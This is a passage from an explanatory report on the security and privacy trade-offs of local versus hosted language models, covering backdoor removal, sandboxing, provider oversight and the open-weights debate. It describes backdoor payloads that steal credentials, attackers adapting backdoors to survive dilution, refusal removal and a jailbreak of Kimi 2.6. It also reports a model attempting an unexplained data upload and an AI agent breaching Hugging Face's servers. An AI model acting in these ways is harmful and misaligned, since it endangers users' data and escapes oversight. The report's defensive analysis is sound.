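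Removing the defender's backdoor then suppressed most of the original backdoors that had survived the planting step. Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of training to remove it. When they trained the model to carry on with the user's task as if the trigger weren't there, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action, the rate fell that low in only 14 of 18. The 40 runs aren't a representative sample, because they include relatively few backdoors that had fully survived the planting step. Results might be worse for those backdoors.

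This worked with mismatched payloads, although Iwahana and colleagues' method largely failed with them. The likely reason is that Huang and colleagues' payloads were all tool calls that interrupted the user's task, so the model could produce them in much the same way. The models had also learned to announce each trigger with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting. All triggers of one type shared a phrase, and no original backdoor fully survived when another with the same type of trigger was planted. A real attacker would be unlikely to train a model to announce its trigger, so these backdoors may have been easier to remove than real ones.

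Some backdoors were harder to remove than others for reasons a user couldn't see. When a model had two to four backdoors at once, planting the defender's own backdoor erased only 36% of them, compared with 56% for single backdoors. Removal also depended on which AI model had written the poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues rebuilt five backdoors that had survived, using examples from another model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but four of the five disappeared when the defender planted a backdoor.

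Removal may also leave part of the backdoor behind. One retrained agent behaved normally, but the activations in some of its middle layers still favoured words connected with the original trigger. The retraining had apparently cut the link between recognising the trigger and acting on it. Whether later fine-tuning could restore that link is an open question.

### Pruning and dilution

Pruning removes or weakens selected parts of a network. The July 2026 pruning method first searches for a short string that makes a model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then finds the neurons (individual units within a layer) that react most strongly to the string, about 0.1% of the total, and scales down their weights. The strings it found were mostly gibberish, but weakening these neurons also disabled the attackers' original triggers. The method also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model,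 cutting the average attack success rate from 57% to 7%.

The search accepted a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as the attacker's own trigger, whose success rate a real defender wouldn't know. It also looked only for compliance with harmful requests. As *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* explains, the search draws on a known technique for defeating models' refusals. That technique works on clean models too, so finding such a string doesn't show that a model has a backdoor.

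Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, dilute the backdoor by blending the suspect model with a clean one. The defender fine-tunes a trusted copy of the base model on a small amount of clean data and averages the two sets of weights. In its simplest form, each new weight is

W = t·W_clean + (1 − t)·W_suspect

where t sets the clean model's share. Suppose the normal answer usually leads the payload by 4 points in the model's scoring, and the trigger adds 6 points to the payload. The payload then wins by 2. If blending halves the trigger's effect to 3 points, the normal answer wins by 1. Real networks don't behave this simply, but the example shows how a partial dilution can stop a payload altogether. The useful skills from fine-tuning suffer less, because the clean model has learned them too. Chen and colleagues also add dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, which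 helps a little more.

Dilution needs clean training data for the same task and a trusted base model, which a user who distrusts the original developer doesn't have. A user who has both could instead fine-tune the base model on the clean data and use that, although it may be less capable because it learned from less data. Attackers can prepare for dilution by subtracting a clean model's weights in advance. In three models, this raised the attack's success rate after dilution from 1–4% to 11–15%.

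The table gives the main results for each method. The dilution figures are for chat models only.

| Method | Models | Attack success before | Attack success after | Effect on ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor, payload type known | Three models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 55–93% | 0–7% | Helpfulness changed little in Llama and Qwen, fell 10–13% in Mistral |
| Dummy backdoor in agents, payload unknown | Qwen3-8B | About 100% | Below 5% in 35 of 40 runs | About 4 percentage points fewer tasks completed with the better training |
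| Neuron pruning | Five models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | 30–82% | 0.2–10% | About 97% kept |
| Dilution | Three models, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | 5–75% | 0–16% | From 14 points worse to 11 points better |

### Why a user can't confirm the removal

The researchers could measure whether retraining had worked because they had planted the backdoors themselves. They prompted the retrained model with the trigger and counted how often the payload appeared. A user who does not know the trigger sees normal answers both before and after retraining, whether or not the backdoor is gone.

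The user also cannot tell whether training has removed an attacker's backdoor by checking whether it removed a dummy backdoor that the user planted. In the 40 agent runs, the dummy never worked more than 2% of the time after the training, but the attacker's backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time in five of the runs.

The user therefore has to rely on results from other people's models. Suppose the accounting office puts the chance that its model has a backdoor at 1%, and uses a method that removed 35 of 40 backdoors in experiments. If the office's backdoor resembles those, the chance falls to about 1 in 800. If there is a 50% chance that the method has no effect on the office's kind of payload, it falls only to about 1 in 180. Even that estimate could be too optimistic if an attacker tested the backdoor against published removal methods before releasing the model.

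Retraining also has practical drawbacks. Like quantisation, it changes the file so that the developer's signature no longer matches, and the user has to keep their own hashes and repeat the tests. It can also damage the model. Some of Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs produced agents that completed almost none of their ordinary tasks, although changing how far each training step moved the weights often avoided this. Retraining makes most sense for a user who is concerned about a particular payload and was going to fine-tune the model anyway.

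### Limiting what the model can reach

A model can act only through other software, so restrictions on that software apply to every command the model issues, whether the command results from a backdoor, a fault in training or an ordinary mistake. Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, giving a program only the access its task requires. A user can apply this rule to a model without knowing anything about its weights.

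The operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files and settings) has to enforce the limits. A prompt that tells the model not to use the network is only a request. Five restrictions cover most local uses:

- **No network access.** The user blocks connections from the machine or virtual machine that runs the model. The model then can't search the web, use online services or install software. A user who needs one of these can permit connections to a few named addresses, at the price of some protection.
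- **Separate credentials.** An agent gets its own account and keys, which open one project and expire soon. If a key leaks, the user can cancel it without changing every other password. Somebody has to set this up, and some tasks will stop halfway because the agent lacks access.
- **Read-only files.** The agent reads the originals but writes only to a separate folder. A person then moves the results into place, which adds a step to every job.
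- **Approval of consequential actions.** A person confirms each payment, deletion or outgoing message. This costs time and attention. If an agent issues 300 commands a day and each takes ten seconds to read, approving all of them takes 50 minutes. Approving only the ten that matter takes less than two.
- **Checks on tool calls.** Software compares each command with the user's request and holds back those that don't fit. The SilentCall monitor wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, which would be about five of the 300.

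The user can easily check these limits by trying, from inside the agent's account, to open a website, read a private file and delete a protected one. If all three attempts fail, the same actions will also fail when a trigger appears, as long as nobody changes the settings. In Cohere's test, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload data and was stopped by the lack of a network connection, even though nobody could establish why it had tried.

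How much usefulness the user gives up depends on the job. The accounting office needs a model that reads documents and writes summaries, so it loses almost nothing by removing network access. A programmer's agent that has to download software, run tests and publish the result would lose much of its value without that access. For that agent, narrow credentials and approval before publishing are more realistic than complete isolation.

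### Payloads that isolation stops, and those it doesn't

Suppose a programmer runs a backdoored coding model on a machine that has no network connection and holds no passwords or keys. When the trigger appears, the model issues a command to collect credentials and upload them. The command finds no credentials and can't upload anything, so the theft fails even if the programmer never learns about the backdoor.

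Isolating the model's machine does not stop people from carrying harmful output off it. Suppose the payload is a subtle security flaw in the code the model writes. A programmer asks for a login page, reads it quickly, and copies it to the company's public website, which puts the flaw on a server that anyone can reach. Biased advice can also get out this way. For example, if the model recommends one supplier too favourably, a manager may place the order.

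| Payload | What stops or limits it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials or private files | No network access, and no secrets on the machine | No web search or online services |
| Deleting or altering files | Read-only originals and backups | An extra step to put results in place |
| Sending money or messages | No access to the accounts, or approval of each action | Waiting for a person |
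| Insecure code | Independent review and security testing before use | A reviewer's time |
| False figures in a summary | A script that compares them with the source documents | Writing and maintaining the script |
| Biased advice | Comparison with independent sources, over many answers | Much of the time the model was meant to save |

Most of the payloads in Huang and colleagues' experiments belong in the first three rows. An agent that can't reach the bank can't transfer money, and one with read-only access can't delete a company's files. None of the payloads was a subtle flaw in work the user had asked for, so the experiments provide little evidence about removing backdoors of that kind.

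### Reviewing what comes out

A review of the model's code helps only if the reviewer doesn't share the model's fault. Asking the model to check its own code is a poor test, since the trigger may still be in the conversation. Another model is better, but if both were fine-tuned from the same base model, they may have inherited the same backdoor. A person, a conventional program that looks for known security flaws, or a model built on a different base gives more independent evidence.

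Suppose a backdoored model puts a flaw in one program in 50, and a reviewer catches 80% of such flaws. One program in 250 then reaches users with the flaw. A second reviewer who also catches 80%, independently of the first, reduces this to one in 1,250. If both reviewers miss the same subtle flaws, the second adds nothing. An attacker would choose a flaw that is hard to notice, so a catch rate measured on ordinary programming mistakes probably overestimates how many of the attacker's flaws a reviewer would catch.

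False figures are easier to deal with, because the correct ones are in the source documents. The accounting office could run the comparison script from its tests on every real summary, which would cover clients and triggers that nobody thought to test. The script would have to check totals that the model calculated itself and flag missing figures as well as wrong ones. It wouldn't detect a misleading sentence with correct numbers.

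Advice is the hardest output to review. A recommendation can be reasonable on its own and still be part of a biased pattern, so the reviewer has to compare many answers, for instance by swapping the names of two suppliers and checking whether the recommendation changes. For an occasional important decision, the user can do the analysis separately and consult the model only for points they might have missed. If every answer needs that much checking, the model saves little work, and it may take less effort to use a model from a source the user trusts more.

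## Privacy gained and provider oversight lost

The provider of a hosted model receives every prompt, which reduces the user's privacy but means the provider can notice a fault or stop a criminal. Running the model locally removes the provider, so the user gains privacy but no longer has someone else who might notice faults. Other people lose whatever protection the provider gave them against malicious users.

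### What a hosted provider can see and be made to disclose

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the provider, but the provider's computers normally have to decrypt it before the model can process it. Whether the provider then keeps the prompt depends on the contract. Consumer services generally store conversations so that people can return to them. Some business customers can arrange zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers after processing them.

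OpenAI routinely keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). News organisations and others suing the company over copyright wanted some of them as evidence, and on 5 January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders to hand over 20 million. The logs are a random sample of conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those of business, education and API customers (who send prompts from their own software), according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). In March the same court also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

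The plaintiffs receive the 20 million logs without names and want them for analysis, not publication. But even without a name, a conversation that mentions a rare illness, a small town and a job at its only school may identify the person who wrote it. OpenAI made a related objection when the judge cited an order that forced Anthropic to produce 5 million samples. Those samples were single prompts with their answers, and OpenAI argued in a letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* that whole conversations are much more likely to expose private information.

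Deleting a conversation doesn't reliably protect it either. According to the law firm Katten's guide *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), the court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. A provider can't hand over text it never stored, so zero retention protects a user better than a promise to delete.

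Providers' terms may also allow more sharing than users expect. In August 2026, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit because the user had accepted terms saying that prompts may go to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). A month later, two users alleged that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent (Konnath, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on that claim.

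Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of feeding their own users' conversations into Claude, Anthropic's model, and training on the answers. It says some of the text contained names, email addresses and company data, and much of it came through services that pass prompts on to whichever model the user selects. Anthropic competes with all three companies. But if the accusation is right, people who run DeepSeek's weights at home avoid a privacy risk that users of DeepSeek's own service face.

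Courts can order the disclosure of local conversations too. Katten explains that US courts generally treat prompts and answers like any other electronic evidence, which a party to a lawsuit must preserve and produce if it controls them. A company that stores its chats on its own server controls them, but it will know about the demand and can contest it, whereas a ChatGPT user whose conversation was in the sample of 20 million had no part in the lawsuit.

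### What can still leave a local machine

Even when a model runs locally, the software around it may send data elsewhere. A chat program may send usage statistics or crash reports to its maker. Some programs list hosted models beside local ones, so a user who picks the wrong one sends the prompt to an outside server. A backup service may also copy the folder that holds the chat history.

Connected tools leak more because they work by sending text out. If an accounting office asks a model with web search whether a client is facing bankruptcy, the search company may receive the client's name. A user can test for such leaks by disconnecting the network and seeing what stops working, or by logging every connection for a day. Isolating the model's machine from the network prevents most of them.

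Local servers are a less obvious problem. An inference engine often runs as a server so that other programs or a phone can send it prompts. Ollama, a popular engine, accepts connections only from its own machine by default and doesn't ask for a password. Changing one setting opens it to other machines, which on a rented server may mean the entire internet.

In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries. The figure covers roughly ten months of scanning, so fewer were reachable on any one day. Nearly half offered tool calling, which lets a model operate other software. A stranger who finds such a server can use it for free, with no provider watching. They may also be able to delete the model or replace it with another, and the owner's checks of the original file would not apply to the replacement. Keeping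 Ollama's default setting or putting a login in front of the server prevents this.

### What a provider does that a file cannot

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). CBS News pointed out a month later that Anthropic could find these cases partly because it runs the models itself.

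In May, a classifier (a separate program that screens requests) blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus better at spreading and evading immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer service. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay network, and informed other AI companies and governments. If those scientists had downloaded an open-weight model, no provider would have seen the first request.

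The same case shows how limited a ban can be. The platform's operator returned within days and later modified the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models. The platform had also hidden the content of its users' prompts by using a service with a zero-retention term, the same kind of contract term that protects a law firm's clients.

In another case, Claude drafted a complete grant application on a different group of viruses in about an hour, and the classifiers didn't block it. They also largely let through two further projects, on toxins, by design, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It concludes that a classifier can't reliably infer intent from technical text, and that only verified users should get the most advanced biological help.

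Providers act on more ordinary misuse far more often. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It can also change its safeguards for every user at once, as it did when it introduced new classifiers after finding people using Claude for weapons software. The developer of an open model can't do this for copies already downloaded. In autumn 2026 the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 to abandon its refusals and told Moonshot, but had received no reply when CBS News published its report. Even if Moonshot had fixed the model quickly, the fix would have reached only the people who chose to install it.

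A provider can't withdraw an open-weight model from users who have already downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* compared the two.

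Anthropic says a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, intended to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the engineering. But the finished system analyses people's data with local models, so the ban had no effect on it.

Honest users who run a model locally also lose a provider that could notice rare mistakes. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in one answer out of 100,000. An office that requests 10,000 answers a year would see such a mistake about once a decade and probably put it down to bad luck. A provider that handles 10 million answers a day would produce about 100 of them daily, and complaints from different customers might reveal a pattern.

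Nobody can change a local user's model without the user's consent. A provider may replace a hosted model overnight, which leaves the customer with test results only for the old model.

### Removing refusals, and attempts to prevent it

Anyone who has a model's weights can train its refusals away or edit them out. The resulting "uncensored" models are also called "abliterated". Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 under that term, according to CBS News, although many are probably repackaged copies of the same few. Some developers also supply a separate filter for harmful requests, but users can leave it out.

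This matters much more for the public than for most local users, who don't want to misuse their own model. A hospital might even prefer a version that doesn't refuse to discuss overdoses. But an uncensored copy comes from someone other than the developer, and its altered weights no longer match the developer's signature, so the hospital would have to trust whoever made it.

Researchers have tried to make refusals and other safeguards harder to remove, with little success so far. *Open Technical Problems* reports that further training has repeatedly undone the best current methods within dozens of steps, where a step is one small update to the weights. Developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but the best independently confirmed result is several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Safeguards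 that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Filtering the training data works better than adding defences after training, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes an experiment with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in which filtering was over ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as those defences. The model performed about as well as before on other tasks. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

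Filtering seems to work for whole fields of knowledge, such as biological threats, but not for habits such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss appears to have been ineffective. Knowledge of hacking is hard to filter because defenders need much of it too. In the experiment with EleutherAI, the filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a document containing the answer, so a search tool could restore much of what the filter had removed.

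Filtering also does little to protect users from hidden behaviour. A filter designed to remove dangerous biology is unlikely to reject a poisoned document about invoices.

Before releasing a model, developers can at least measure what a determined person could do with it. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks and concluded that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. As of March 2026, *Open Technical Problems* had identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers alone decide whether to release a model, and that they have no common standard. They propose stricter conditions for more capable models, including access for verified users only in some high-risk fields.

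### The argument over open weights

The July letter in defence of open weights had more than 270 signatories by 3 August 2026 (full text in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). The signatories concede that nobody can recall released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they think a ban would be worse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers have, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They add that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

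In July an AI agent system broke into some of Hugging Face's servers, and the company wanted a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading hosted models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes that no stolen credentials left its systems during the analysis.

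The company says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, sees the problem as incident responders having no verified way to get past those safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. She recommends keeping a vetted local model as a backup. Vetting matters because a model that analyses an attack reads text the attacker wrote, which could include a trigger.

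Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including the claim that open weights give customers more control. But he rejects the assumption that wide access must help defenders more than attackers in his reply on Anthropic's website. He argues that in biology an attacker might act quickly while a defence takes years. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

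Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software for running open ones. The UK AI Security Institute, which sells neither, calls open-weight systems the "lifeblood" of open AI research but warns that they can spread harmful abilities quickly and irreversibly. It says no current technique offers a hard guarantee of safety.

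The letter's comparison with open-source software seems right for accidental faults. Many people can examine an open model, and users who want a safer version will install it. The comparison fails for deliberate misuse, because somebody who downloaded a model to plan an attack will keep the old version.

Almost all of the risk to the public from lost provider oversight comes from the decision to publish a model's weights. Once they are public, a hospital that declines to run them does not restore oversight of criminals who do. That risk is a good reason for developers to test a model before release, but it gives an honest user little reason to avoid one that is already available.

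### Checking the provider

Outsiders have trouble judging how well provider oversight works. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries in its biological cases because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. This is reasonable, but it means nobody else can check the cases. The count of 832 banned accounts also doesn't show what share of malicious accounts Anthropic caught. It could be 90% of about 920 or 10% of about 8,300.

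A provider may also be the source of the problem. OpenAI's models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. In its statement, OpenAI mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Its president, Greg Brockman, then told Fortune that these were two of a "combination of different models". Outsiders couldn't establish the full list themselves.

Monitoring for misuse also means examining harmless use. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Suppose a provider handles a million conversations a day, of which ten are seriously harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag nine harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. A person or another model then has to read more than 1,000 private conversations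 to find the nine harmful ones.

### Arrangements between hosted and local

Confidential computing tries to give the user a provider's hardware without letting the provider read the data. It relies on processors that encrypt a program's memory and keep the key inside the chip, so that even the machine's owner sees only scrambled data. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The provider loads the model and its software into the protected memory.
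2. The chip signs an attestation, as in certified training, that contains a hash of the software.
3. The user's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version the user has decided to trust.
4. If they match, the user's computer sends the prompt, encrypted so that only the protected program can read it.
5. The program decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

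The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers with physical access to the machine have broken the protection of some processors. The hash helps only if someone has read the software behind it, because a program that logs every prompt also has a valid hash. The provider can still see who connects, when, and roughly how much text they send. Attestation also does not detect hidden behaviour in the model, and a backdoored model runs normally in protected memory.

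Confidential computing removes only some of the provider's oversight. The provider can no longer read prompts to look for misuse, but it still knows who its customers are and can close their accounts or withdraw a faulty model. Customers don't hold the weights, so they can't modify the model to remove its refusals. The provider could also run a classifier inside the protected memory that blocks dangerous requests and reports only that it did so. Users could check the published code to confirm that no other information leaves the protected memory, but nobody could read the flagged conversations to identify false alarms.

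Privacy-preserving usage analysis lets a provider study conversations without its staff reading them. In Anthropic's system Clio, for instance, a model summarises each conversation without personal details, and software groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. Analysts see descriptions of the remaining groups, which might show that hundreds of people are asking about the same drug interaction. The minimum group size protects individual patients' privacy, but it also hides an attacker who is working alone. The provider's computers still process the original text, so a court could demand any stored logs even though employees don't read them.

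An organisation can monitor a local model itself by logging prompts and answers, checking tool calls, and investigating anything odd, all without sending data outside. Its staff know the work, so they may spot a wrong figure that a provider would miss. But the organisation sees only its own use, which is seldom enough to reveal a rare fault. Employees may also object to a manager reading their prompts, and the logs are sensitive data that the organisation has to protect.

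Organisations running the same model could share fault reports, which would partly make up for the small number of cases each one sees. A report needs only the hash of the model file, the kind of task and a description of what went wrong, with no client or patient data. The developer could then announce the fault, though each user would have to install the correction.

### Three ways to summarise patient notes

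Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise 200 sets of patient notes a day. It could use an ordinary hosted service under a contract that lets the provider keep the notes for 30 days. It could use a confidential cloud, where a provider supplies the model and the hospital checks the attestation. Or it could run an open-weight model on a workstation with no network connection.

| | Hosted service | Confidential cloud | Offline workstation |
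|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the notes | Hospital staff, authorised staff at the provider, and anyone a court allows to see stored notes | Hospital staff, unless the chip or the software inside it fails | Hospital staff and anyone who gets into the machine |
| Who can detect a fault | The hospital, and the provider from stored notes and other customers' complaints | The hospital, and the provider from complaints or from a checker inside the protected memory | The hospital, unless other users share their reports |
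| Who can correct it | The provider, for all customers at once | The provider, after which the hospital has to approve the new hash | The hospital, by installing and testing another model |

If the model left out a patient's allergy in one summary out of 10,000, the hospital's 73,000 summaries a year would include about seven such omissions. If doctors noticed half of them, the IT department would get three or four reports a year, probably from different wards, and perhaps nobody would connect them.

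A hosted provider that makes two million such summaries a day would leave out about 200 allergies daily. It has both the notes and the summaries, so it could find the fault by comparing them, if its contracts allow this and it thinks to look. Under zero retention, it would depend on complaints, much like the confidential provider. Once either provider found the fault, it could replace the model for every customer. The hospital might not hear about the change, and the new model could have a fault that the old one didn't have.

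On the workstation, the hospital would have to do the comparison itself. A script that checks whether every allergy in the notes also appears in the summary would catch most of the seven omissions before a doctor relied on them. The hospital could also use this script in the other two arrangements, since it has the notes and the summaries in all three.

The best choice therefore depends partly on the hospital's staff. A large hospital that can write such checks, test new models and secure the workstation gives up little by working offline and keeps its patients' notes in the building. A small clinic with nobody to do this work might run a faulty model for years. Its patients could be safer with a hosted service or a confidential cloud, even though their notes would leave the clinic.
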